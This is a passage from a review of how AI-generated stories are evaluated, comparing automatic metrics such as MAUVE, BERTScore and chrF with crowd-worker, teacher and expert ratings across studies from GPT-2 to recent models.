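The similarity term compares the model's internal representation of the candidate token with that of the earlier token it most resembles. With α = 0, the method always picks the most probable token. A higher α makes it avoid tokens too similar to earlier ones.

Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, had GPT2-XL continue 32-token openings from news articles, Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books. Four native speakers saw pairs of continuations in random order and judged which was more likely to have been written by a human, considering coherence, fluency and content. On the book stories, contrastive decoding had a MAUVE of 93.2 and contrastive search 84.7, but raters preferred contrastive search 67% to 32%. The results for news and Wikipedia were similar.

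MAUVE was right about some decoding methods. It scored contrastive decoding slightly above nucleus sampling for stories, and raters in an earlier comparison had preferred contrastive decoding 64% to 32%. It also gave only 2.7 to the mostly repetitive text generated by always taking the most probable token. But it ranked contrastive search below top-k, nucleus and typical sampling.

Repetition may explain part of the disagreement. Contrastive decoding produced more repetitive text, with a diversity of 86.4% against 93.1% for contrastive search. Su and Xu calculated MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of texts that ran to 256, so any repetition in the second half did not affect the score. Su helped invent contrastive search, so an independent replication would be useful, although the raters came from an outside company.

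The cutoff length can even change which method scores higher. *Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024) compares contrastive search with a variant that adjusts its settings as it generates text. With stories cut at 64 tokens, the variant had the higher MAUVE score, 87.0 to 84.2. At 96 tokens it scored lower, 83.7 to 87.8, and at 128 it was slightly higher again.

Despite these problems, researchers have kept using MAUVE to choose decoding settings. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) did so for WritingPrompts and Wikipedia, but had people judge only the Wikipedia texts. It also treats the similarity between the embeddings of a prompt and its continuation as a measure of coherence. When GPT2-XL always took the most probable token, 82% of the word pairs in its stories were duplicates, yet those stories scored 56.3 for similarity to the prompt, compared with 27.1 for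 the human stories. The measure favors continuations that keep repeating the prompt over those that take the premise somewhere new.

### HANNA: 72 scores against human ratings

Chhun and colleagues ran the most thorough test of automatic scores on WritingPrompts. Their dataset, HANNA, has one human story and ten model stories for each of 96 prompts, or 1,056 stories in total. Three of the ten systems were built specifically for stories, including the fusion model. The other seven were general language models, including two versions of GPT-2, which the researchers fine-tuned on WritingPrompts.

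Three experienced Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria, for a total of 19,008 ratings. The instructions described every point on each scale. A 5 for engagement meant that the rater wished there were a sequel, and a 5 for surprise meant that the ending was unexpected but made possible by earlier clues. Workers also had to write the name of the first character mentioned, and Chhun and colleagues rejected ratings made in under 30 seconds.

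The last two columns of the table give, for each criterion, the highest Kendall's tau that any of the 72 automatic scores reached.

| Criterion | What raters judged | Human stories | Best system | Best tau, story level | Best tau, system level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Match with the prompt | 4.17 | 2.81 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | Whether the story makes sense | 4.43 | 3.31 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
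| Empathy | How well they understood the characters' emotions | 3.22 | 2.47 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Surprise | How surprising the ending was | 3.15 | 2.22 | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| Engagement | How much the story engaged them | 3.88 | 2.92 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Complexity | How elaborate the story is | 3.73 | 2.80 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Average of all six | | 3.76 | 2.73 | | |

The human stories averaged 3.76, about a point above the best system, a GPT-2 trained with a marker at the end of each paragraph or prompt. Ordinary GPT-2 scored almost the same as that system, at 2.72. All three systems designed for stories scored lower than both, and the fusion model averaged only 2.14.

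The measured gap between people and GPT-2 may be somewhat too wide. Raters saw the human story, labelled as such, next to every story they judged, to help them calibrate their ratings. When they rated the human story itself, they saw the same text twice and could tell that a person had written it. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, the human story appeared unlabelled among the others, and raters scored a large GPT-2 and the human writers about the same. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the labels probably do not fully explain the different results.

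Ten systems make 45 pairs. At the system level, a tau of 0.78 means the automatic score matches the raters' order on 40 of those pairs, and a tau of 0.60 means it matches on 36. At the story level, excluding ties, the best scores matched the raters' order on only about 62% to 72% of pairs, and guessing would match on 50%.

Even the system-level results are less impressive than they look. With 72 scores and only ten systems, a few scores are likely to match the raters' ranking well by luck, and the table shows only the best. For most criteria, correlations dropped when Chhun and colleagues first removed some of the weaker systems, so the correlations had come partly from easy comparisons. BaryScore, another embedding-based comparison with the reference, had the highest tau for all six criteria except relevance. But it performed so poorly at identifying which of two systems was significantly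 better that Chhun and colleagues considered it unsuitable for that purpose.

Length explains some of the successes. The best story-level score for complexity was chrF, which counts the sequences of characters that a story shares with the reference. It had a tau of 0.43, but story length alone had a tau of 0.40. Longer stories have more room for characters and plot, and they also contain more of the reference's words. For relevance, some of the best scores compared the story with the prompt and ignored the reference, which makes sense because a story can follow the prompt without resembling another story.

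The ratings were also noisy. The average of the three raters' scores had a reliability of 0.28 for surprise, 0.29 for coherence and 0.56 for complexity, where 1 is perfect. The automatic scores did best on complexity. Averaging over the prompts removes much of this noise too, which further raises the system-level correlations.

Chhun and colleagues left the human stories out of all the correlations because they were outliers. Human stories had the highest ratings and, by construction, perfect scores on the measures that use a reference, so including them would have made those measures look better than they were. Chhun and colleagues recommend replacing BLEU and ROUGE with chrF for single stories and BARTScore for systems. BARTScore measures how probable one text is, given another, according to the language model BART. But they strongly advise researchers to rely on human ratings.

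### Do the scores work for current models?

The systems in HANNA often wrote stories that made little sense, which made them easier to tell apart. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested several text statistics on much better writing. They took 100 human stories from WritingPrompts and 100 stories by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, written from other prompts in the dataset. Readers rated the stories on 11 qualities, such as originality, fluency and overall creativity, without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the model stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

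Most of the correlations between the seven statistics and the ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a story's wording does not already occur on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive grammar and how elaborate readers found a story. Length could also explain this, since repetition is measured by how well a file-compression program shrinks the sequence of parts of speech, and longer texts usually compress better. Among the model stories alone, the only statistic with any correlation stronger than 0.2 was how much a story's sentences differed in meaning from one another. Readers gave slightly lower ratings to stories whose sentences differed more.

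Tutone and colleagues also tested a version of distinct-n that is meant to correct for length. It divides the number of different words N by the number to expect in a text of C words drawn at random from a vocabulary of V words:

E[N] = V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

The adjustment barely corrects distinct-1 for story length. The formula treats all words as equally likely, so with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, its expected count for a 500-word story is 496 different words. A real story has far fewer because it uses "the" and "was" dozens of times. Since 496 is so close to 500, the adjusted score is within 1% of ordinary distinct-1 and still falls as stories get longer. Its correlations with surprise, originality and value were weakly negative and not statistically significant.

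The human ratings have weaknesses too. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, which would weaken the correlation with even a very good measure. Also, 105 of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian translation, while several of the statistics rely on tools made for English, so some raters were probably judging different words from the ones the programs counted. Even so, the results give no reason to think that statistics that failed on GPT-2's stories work on GPT-5.2's.

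Tutone and colleagues did not test any score that uses a reference, but reviews advise against using such scores for stories. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) reports that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgment, and that BERTScore and BARTScore capture meaning better but still do not match human standards well. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) adds that scores that use a reference tend to underestimate language models. This would be expected if a model's story loses points for every difference from one person's story.

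*MORABLES* (2025) tested BERTScore on a related task, writing morals for fables. People rated how well morals written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3 fitted their fables, and the correlation between these ratings and BERTScore was 0.28 to 0.35. BERTScore would probably do no better on story continuations, because a prompt has far more suitable stories than a fable has suitable morals.

*What Comes Next?* (2026) reports a more favourable result, from a test in which models narrate stories that combine text with other media. Across 32 configurations, BERTScore and a model judge had a rank correlation of 0.70. However, one of the judge's criteria was agreement with the reference narration, so the two scores partly measured the same thing, and the test did not compare either score with human ratings. BERTScore also ranged only from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10, while the judge's scores ranged from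 3.3 to 9.4.

None of these newer tests includes MAUVE, which would probably do badly. When a current model writes polished stories of 200 to 500 words, as Tutone and colleagues requested, the collection looks quite different from three years of Reddit posts. MAUVE would give the model a lower score for that difference, even though readers in the same experiment liked both kinds of story about equally.

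## Ratings by crowd workers and teachers

Researchers test automatic scores by comparing them with human ratings, so the ratings need to be reliable. In a typical study, raters score 100 to 200 stories on five-point scales for grammar, coherence, relevance and enjoyment. Karpinska and colleagues ran this kind of study several times on the same stories to see whether the average ratings stayed consistent. They used GPT-2, so the scores are out of date, but most of their findings are about the raters.

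### What the surveyed papers left out

The 45 papers in their survey used 2 to 11 raters per text and 12 to 1,000 texts. Many omitted details needed to judge the results. Fourteen left out the number of raters, 32 left out the qualifications workers needed, and 35 left out the pay. Only 11 mentioned testing workers' English or restricting the task to English-speaking countries, although every text was in English.

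For their own experiments, Karpinska and colleagues took 200 prompts from the WritingPrompts test set. Each prompt had one story by a human and one by a medium-sized GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on the dataset. They cut all the stories to at most 150 words. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story, and they recruited new workers for each experiment.

At first the workers rated only human stories, while the researchers tightened the entry requirements. With no requirements, the average coherence rating was 3.92. It was 4.07 when workers needed an approval rate above 90%, 3.85 when they also needed 1,000 approved tasks, and 4.11 when they also had to live in an English-speaking country. Approval rates are a weak filter because the people who post tasks rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or higher. Country mattered more,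 since workers outside English-speaking countries who met the other requirements gave the same stories an average of only 3.45.

### The same stories on three days

Karpinska and colleagues then ran the strictest version on two more weekdays, starting at the same time of day. The average relevance rating was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. The average enjoyment rating rose from 3.37 to 3.73, then fell to 3.42. On the second day, the raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance on grammar, coherence and enjoyment.

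The stories were the same, so these differences came from which workers took the task. A quarter of a point is a large difference in this field. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, for example, the scores for all nine decoding settings were within 0.06 of one another.

Some workers probably did not read the stories they rated. Mechanical Turk records how long each task stays open, but workers often open several at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had a median of 13 seconds by this measure. Excluding everyone with a median under 40 seconds removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments.

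The measure could be unfair to someone who reads ten stories in ten browser tabs and then submits the ratings together. But on the second day, removing the fast workers raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the 4.38 that English teachers later gave the same stories. This suggests that the filter mostly removed careless ratings.

### Separately, side by side, and by teachers

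The main experiment compared three ways of rating GPT-2's stories. In the first, workers saw only GPT-2's stories, and the researchers compared their scores with other workers' scores for the human stories. In the second, workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt and rated both. In the third, three English teachers rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second batch.

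| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, separately | Human (three days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Workers, separately | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
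| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

When workers saw the stories separately, the result depended on the day. GPT-2 was 0.27 behind people on relevance compared with the first day's ratings, but only 0.02 behind compared with the third day's. It was slightly ahead on enjoyment compared with the first day and on grammar compared with the second. This variation would not have been visible in ratings from only one day. Most of the surveyed papers had also shown workers their models' stories separately.

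When workers rated human and GPT-2 stories side by side, they scored GPT-2's clearly lower on everything except grammar. The teachers' ratings showed the same pattern with wider gaps. On coherence, the teachers gave GPT-2 3.73, close to the 3.82 from workers who saw only its stories. Teachers and workers differed mainly in how highly they rated the coherence of the human stories. (The paper's text compares the teachers' 3.73 with 4.11, but 4.11 was the workers' score for human stories on the first day.) On relevance, the teachers scored GPT-2 much lower than the workers did, at 2.54 against 3.44.

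Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts where possible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of expertise. The same three teachers rated both batches, so they had read 200 human stories before they saw any by GPT-2. The workers in the separate condition had no human stories to compare with, and might also have noticed the drop in quality if they had rated 200 of them first.

### Why a second story changes the scores

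When only the ends of the scale are labeled, raters tend to decide what a 3 means by comparing the stories they have seen. Someone who has read only GPT-2's stories may give a 4 to one that merely stays on topic, then lower it to a 2 after reading a human story for the same prompt. Settling on a consistent standard this way is called calibration. The teachers said calibrating took them 10 to 20 stories and that they had to recalibrate for the GPT-2 batch. Most of the workers rated only one or two stories in total.

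Seeing two stories together might also encourage raters to exaggerate a small difference. The grammar scores are some evidence against this, since workers gave the two kinds of story 3.83 and 3.82 and so did not mark one of them down on every scale.

Another objection to putting a human story next to the model's is that raters may judge how similar the two are. For this reason, Sagarkar, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Signals in Generated Stories*, did not show the original continuation to workers who were rating single-sentence continuations of a short story. This could easily happen with a writing prompt. If the human story treats the premise as a comedy, a model's serious version may look like a misreading, although the prompt allows both.

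Raters can tell better continuations from worse ones without seeing a reference for the same prompt. Sagarkar and colleagues drew their 4,586 continuations from human writers, several versions of a neural model, and a program that copied a sentence from a similar story. Crowd workers rated overall quality on a ten-point scale without seeing the original sentence. Human continuations averaged 7.22, copied sentences 5.68 and the best neural version 4.61. The neural models were weak, which made the sources easier to tell apart.

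Sagarkar and colleagues also limited each worker to 150 continuations and adjusted the scores of workers who were unusually harsh or lenient on average. This adjustment works only if every worker sees a similar mix of texts. In the separate condition of Karpinska and colleagues, some people saw only GPT-2's stories. Adjusting their low scores for harshness would have removed the difference the study was meant to measure.

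### Telling people from GPT-3

Asking raters whether a person or a machine wrote a story avoids the problem of what a score of 3 means. In Clark, August and colleagues (2021), *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, workers judged five texts each this way. The 50 human stories came from WritingPrompts and all began with "Once upon a time". GPT-2 and GPT-3 each wrote 50 more from the same four words, after seeing three human stories as examples. The researchers cut every text at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words.

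For each model, 130 workers judged whether stories were written by a human or a machine. They were right 62% of the time with GPT-2 and 48% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Workers were about as confident in both tests, choosing "definitely" human or machine for 52% of the stories in the GPT-2 test and 48% in the GPT-3 test.

Clark and colleagues read 150 explanations that workers gave in the GPT-3 tests, which covered news articles and recipes as well as stories. Nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and a quarter concerned content. Workers cited spelling mistakes as signs of both human and machine writing. One GPT-3 story describes a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son. A worker took this for a human touch that a machine would not understand.

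The researchers then tried three short kinds of training with new workers. One group got written advice to look for repetition and factual errors and to ignore grammar and style. Another practised on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The last group practised on three pairs of texts, in which a human and a machine had continued the same opening. Accuracy on stories was 50%, 57% and 56% respectively, none of them significantly better than the 48% without training. Practising on single texts raised accuracy significantly, from 50% to 55%, only when Clark and colleagues combined all three types of text.

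Training changed what people paid attention to more than how often they were right. After practising on single texts, workers cited content in twice as large a share of their reasons, but their agreement on stories stayed close to chance, with an alpha of 0.06. The training also used only three examples, while the teachers needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a rating standard.

Failing to identify the author does not mean that the stories were equally good, because a reader can prefer one story without knowing which one a machine wrote. A reader can also identify a machine's story correctly because it has no mistakes. The test covered only about the first 100 words of each story.

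### When the human stories scored lower

Two years later, GPT-3's stories scored higher than people's. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) compared GPT-3 with three smaller models on 20 prompts from WritingPrompts, using five stories for each prompt, including a human one. To find careful workers, they set a trial task that mixed a human story and near-gibberish from a very simple language model with five other stories. Only 10 of 100 workers passed by rating the human story at least 3.5 on average and the near-gibberish at most 2.

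The selected workers rated GPT-3's stories 4.67 for coherence and 4.28 for relevance, compared with 4.22 and 3.05 for the human stories. A separate group of university volunteers, rating stories for 20 other prompts, also rated GPT-3 higher on all five scales, though its leads on relevance and interest were not significant.

But Xie and colleagues had cut the human stories to their first ten sentences, so many had no ending, while GPT-3 wrote short, complete stories. They acknowledge that this lowered the human scores. On ROCStories, where the human stories are complete, the workers rated the human stories slightly higher on coherence, 4.58 to 4.43. The volunteers still preferred GPT-3, but by 0.35, compared with 0.58 on WritingPrompts. Cutting the stories probably explains a good part of GPT-3's lead, but not all of it.

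Even the selected workers often disagreed. All three gave the same relevance score to 33% of the WritingPrompts stories, the same coherence score to 17% and the same interest score to 13%. Xie and colleagues calculated the correlation between each rater's scores and the average of the other two. It was 0.74 for relevance and 0.70 for coherence, but 0.51 for fluency, because some workers were much stricter about grammar than others. Among the volunteers, the correlation for fluency was 0.36.

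The correlations for coherence and relevance can't be compared with the agreement in the earlier studies, though they look much better. Xie and colleagues calculated them over all five sources together, including a model whose stories averaged 2.63 for coherence. Raters easily agree that such stories are worse than GPT-3's. Karpinska and colleagues calculated agreement separately for human stories and for GPT-2's, which leaves only the harder comparisons between stories from the same source.

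### What disagreement means

Low agreement does not always mean that raters were careless. Suppose two raters score ten stories for grammar. Each gives one story a 4 and the rest 5s, but they choose different stories for the 4. They agree on eight stories, yet Krippendorff's alpha is about −0.06. Alpha is low because nearly all the scores are 5s, so the raters would agree about as often if they assigned the same scores at random.

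This is one consequence of a ceiling effect, in which most scores are so close to the top of the scale that they no longer show differences. The effect was already present in the grammar ratings for GPT-2's stories, where the teachers gave an average of 4.56 and their alpha was 0.00. In the study by Xie and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 4.67 for coherence, so a better model could score at most a third of a point higher.

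The teachers had no shared view of which stories were enjoyable, with alphas of −0.01 for human stories and −0.07 for GPT-2's. A ceiling cannot explain this disagreement, because their scores varied widely and averaged 3.69 for human stories and 2.96 for GPT-2's. Karpinska and colleagues repeated the experiment with three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the alphas for enjoyment were again close to zero, at 0.01 and 0.05.

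Yet both groups of teachers enjoyed the human stories more on average. This is possible because alpha measured agreement on stories within each batch, whereas the averages compared the batches. Three teachers can each like a different third of the human stories and still all find GPT-2's stories duller. So ratings can rank two sources correctly even when the average score of a single story is unreliable.

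Two of the teachers met twice, for about two hours each time, to reconsider 60 cases where they had differed most on grammar, coherence or relevance. The researchers left out enjoyment because they considered it too subjective to settle. In about a fifth of the cases, the earlier disagreement was a lapse. In others, one teacher had missed some background knowledge, or they disagreed about whether slang that suited the prompt counted as bad grammar. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences came from how strict each teacher was.

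In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that such differences should not count as errors. They collected 15,000 judgments from creative professionals, on scales that included visual appeal, and distinguish shared standards of good practice from legitimate differences in taste. On this view, an alpha near zero for enjoyment reflects differences in readers' tastes. Researchers would still need many readers with different tastes, not just three teachers, to learn how widely a model's stories appeal.

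There is good evidence that experts notice faults that crowd workers miss. The Upwork teachers also rated human stories higher than GPT-2's for coherence, 4.55 to 3.99. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?*, language models and three English teachers answered the same questions, and the teachers rated human stories higher than GPT-2's on all four scales, including grammar. Experts need not cost much more. Karpinska and colleagues paid crowd workers $144 to rate 200 stories, the first group of teachers $187.50 and the second $262.50.

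Averages can mislead even when the raters are better. Suppose one model's two stories both score 4, and another model's score 5 and 2. The first model has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. But a 5 covers everything from very good to extraordinary, and a reader who found the second model's best story extraordinary might well prefer that model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove that rating scales can reverse people's true preferences. When they had people rate stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes in the standard way, the ratings showed fewer than half of the expected preferences for larger models. Their own method, in which people assess whole systems, recovered the expected order by size.

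### Ratings of current models

Recent blind ratings provide little evidence that general scales for fluency and coherence can still separate good models. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, stories by GPT-5.2 and four other models averaged 3.63 for fluency and human stories averaged 3.44, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their definition of fluency included whether ideas followed logically, so it partly covered coherence too. Readers rated the models' stories significantly higher on only two of the 11 qualities, how elaborate they were and how authentic the voice seemed. The authenticity result was the weaker of the two and, with 11 comparisons, could easily be due to chance.

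These averages are far below 5, so a ceiling effect is not the main problem. With only 20 stories per model, the study was too small to detect modest differences, and it did not compare the models with one another. Judging by the spread of the ratings, two of the models would have had to differ by more than half a point for the difference to be significant. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take roughly 600 stories per model.

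Longer texts by current models score closer to the top of the rating scale. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ten people rated a small sample of books by models such as GPT-5.1. Relevance, coherence and fluency all averaged above 4. Engagement, empathy, surprise and complexity averaged lower, though still above 3.3. These scales therefore have more room to show improvement, but they also depend more on taste.

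Some researchers have dropped the older scales altogether. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had non-experts rate only creativity, and stories made entirely by AI scored higher than those made entirely by people. The human stories were unusual, though, because one person planned each story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it, and a single writer might have done better.

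Other studies ask annotators narrower questions. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), three annotators who did not know who had written the stories first marked the stages of the plot, then answered questions such as whether the story was complete. The reliability of their combined scores was 0.58 for completeness and 0.64 for a score based on the marked stages, compared with 0.29 for coherence in HANNA. Human writers scored clearly higher than the models. The task was to retell an existing story with a change to its events, which gives annotators more to check than a free continuation does. Even so, their agreement on whether the story was logical was only 0.36.

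Raters still find it hard to check a whole story for contradictions. For *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), two people rated 300 passages that models had written to fill gaps in stories. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for coherence but only 0.49 for narrative consistency. To judge consistency, a rater has to remember what the rest of the story has established, while a few neighbouring sentences are often enough to judge coherence.

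## How the choice of human stories and readers changes the result

The same model can be rated better or worse than human writers depending on who wrote the human stories and who reads them. Even careful raters can only compare the model's stories with the human stories they are given. When a study finds that a model writes better than humans, those humans may be forum users, creative writing students or Nobel Prize winners, and the readers may range from business students to literary agents.

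### GPT-4 against published authors and students

Two studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about GPT-4. In one, *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues took 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, including work by Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story to match each of the 12. To score the stories, the researchers used 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a story's world is believable to the senses and whether its ending works. They adapted these from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from 1966 and measure how inventive people are.

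Ten experts, including creative writing professors and literary agents, read the stories in shuffled groups of four, without authors' names. Three experts judged each group. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while GPT-4's and Claude's passed close to 30% and GPT-3.5's about 9%. The experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time.

The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, averaging 0.41 after correction for chance. They agreed more on how many tests each story passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between experts, although the very unequal sources made agreement easier, as they did for Xie and colleagues.

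All three models are long out of date, and the setup favoured the human writers. They had chosen their own plots, whereas the models wrote from a one-sentence summary of somebody else's. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues wanted to compare the writing rather than plot invention, but a plot that suits one writer's strengths may give another very little to work with. The models' stories were also too short, so the researchers had them expand each one repeatedly, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of the original's length. This could easily spoil a story's pacing, which is one of the 14 tests.

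In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams asked twelve models and five creative writing students to describe an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, in Toole's style. Each model wrote five stories and each student wrote one. Ten raters, also creative writing students, scored the stories out of 100 without knowing who had written them. GPT-4 averaged 80.2, Claude 74.4 and the students 70.1.

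Half the points were for general craft, such as plot and originality, and half were for meeting the prompt's specific demands. GPT-4 led the students by 4.1 points on craft and by 6.0 on meeting the prompt's demands. Two items, command of the epic genre and the description of the fight, account for more than half of its total lead. The students scored higher on originality and dark humour, so a rater who cared mostly about those qualities would have preferred their stories.

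With only ten ratings per source, GPT-4's overall lead was not statistically significant. It became significant when Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams treated the ten rubric items as separate scores, for a total of 100 per source. But those scores are not independent, because each set of ten came from one rater judging one story.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams think their result differs from that of *Art or Artifice?* mainly because the *New Yorker* writers were more accomplished and could choose their own plots. They also point out that the *New Yorker* stories were online and might have been in the models' training data. That would have helped the models, so it cannot explain why the models lost so heavily.

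### Trained writers and fine-tuned models

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers between these two levels. Almost all had completed or were taking a master of fine arts (MFA), the usual American degree for creative writers, and many had published in literary magazines. The writers and the models wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors.

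Writers and models had to imitate an author in a passage whose plot was given, not continue a story freely. The instructions included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what happens in the passage. For a passage by Ottessa Moshfegh, they specified that the narrator records the news on September 11 and keeps watching the footage.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from the same instructions as the writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. Three of the MFA writers and five general readers judged each pair of human and model passages without knowing which was which, and the majority in each group decided the result. No writer judged their own work.

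| Condition | Experts preferred the human passage | General readers preferred the human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Models only prompted (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |

The experts therefore went from strongly preferring the human writing to preferring the model's in 62% of pairs. General readers favoured the model both times, but the first result, 56% to 44%, could be due to chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 516 general readers chose the prompted models' passages for quality in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. Their overall preference for the models' passages was statistically significant, but they had no preference about which passage was closer to the author's style.

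The fine-tuned model had an advantage over the writers because fine-tuning used on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt with its 20 excerpts, though some writers presumably knew the authors' books already. The writers were also working in someone else's voice. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate a famous author better than a well-trained young writer can, but a story with the writer's own plot and style might still be better than anything the model would write.

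The judges' explanations give some idea of why the groups differed. General readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and what the characters were thinking, and they agreed with one another far more. But one expert, after learning that a machine had written passages they preferred, admitted looking "primarily for just readability".

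### Do reader profiles explain the conflict?

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that results conflict largely because readers value different things. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Three of these are HANNA, with its forum stories and crowd workers, and the data from *Art or Artifice?* and *A Confederacy of Models*. The other two contain invented film synopses. In one, business students rated synopses of about 80 words, half from public film databases and half by BART-large, a small language model. In the other, six literary experts rated longer synopses by GPT-4 and the Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron.

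Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, readability, the variety of rhetorical devices, and how much the sentiment changes. To make readers comparable, they added up each reader's scores for a text and rescaled the totals:

preference = (score − reader's lowest score) / (reader's highest score − reader's lowest score)

If a reader's totals ran from 10 to 30, a story with a total of 25 would get (25 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.75. Marco and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each reader. It used the differences between two texts' features to predict which text the reader preferred, and it estimated how much each feature contributed to its predictions. Finally, they grouped readers for whom similar features mattered.

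The readers fell into two groups. Most of the crowd workers and business students were in the first, whose choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Most of the literary experts were in the second, whose choices depended more on themes, rhythm, rhetorical devices and sentiment. The creative writing students were split between the two.

The profiles seem to fit the conflicting results, but so do other explanations. The table lists several comparisons, roughly in order of how accomplished the human writers were.

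| Human writers | Readers | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum users | Crowd workers | GPT-2 and similar systems | Humans 3.76 out of 5, best system 2.73 |
| Forum users | Mostly Italian readers | GPT-5.2 and four others | Creativity: humans 3.16 out of 5, models 3.27 |
| Authors of film synopses | Business students | BART-large | Readers favoured the model 57.59% of the time |
| Creative writing students | Creative writing students | GPT-4 | Humans 70.1 out of 100, GPT-4 80.2 |
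| MFA-trained writers | General readers | Three prompted models | Readers chose the human passage in 44.0% of pairs |
| MFA-trained writers | MFA-trained writers | The same three models | Readers chose the human passage in 82.7% of pairs |
| Patricio Pron | Literary experts | GPT-4 | Readers favoured the model 13.12% of the time |
| *New Yorker* authors | Professors, agents and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Humans passed 84.7% of tests, models at most 30% |

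The most accomplished writers also had the most expert readers, so most of these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the writers' skill from that of the readers' expertise. Marco and colleagues' analysis has the same problem, because each dataset has only one kind of reader. The synopses that the business students read contained an average of 1.7 kinds of rhetorical device when written by a person and 0.7 when written by BART, while the stories in *Art or Artifice?* contained about ten. A critic who valued rhetorical variety would have found almost none in the synopses, and might well have been grouped with the business students.

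The profiles also cannot explain why readers in the same group disagreed. Most of HANNA's crowd workers and most of the business students were in the group that valued readability, but the crowd workers rated human stories far above every system's, while the students slightly preferred the model's. This is probably because the texts differed. HANNA's systems often wrote stories that made little sense, and a model can more easily avoid this in 80 words.

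The creative writing students favoured AI stories only 22.95% of the time across all 12 models, several of which were very weak. But the same students had scored GPT-4 ten points above the human writers, which is the result that most needs explaining.

The data also have problems. Marco and colleagues measure vocabulary, one of the features that supposedly matter to general readers, by dividing the number of words by another count. This can't give a negative number, yet they report averages of −646 for the human synopses and −239 for BART's. They also describe all the ratings as blind, although they report that some participants in the business students' experiment saw labels stating who had written the texts.

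Chakrabarty and Dhillon provide better evidence that readers matter, because their experts and general readers judged the same passages. The two groups differed by 38.7 percentage points when the models were only prompted, but by 6.7 points after fine-tuning. So the effect of expertise also depends on what people are reading, as Marco and colleagues would expect.

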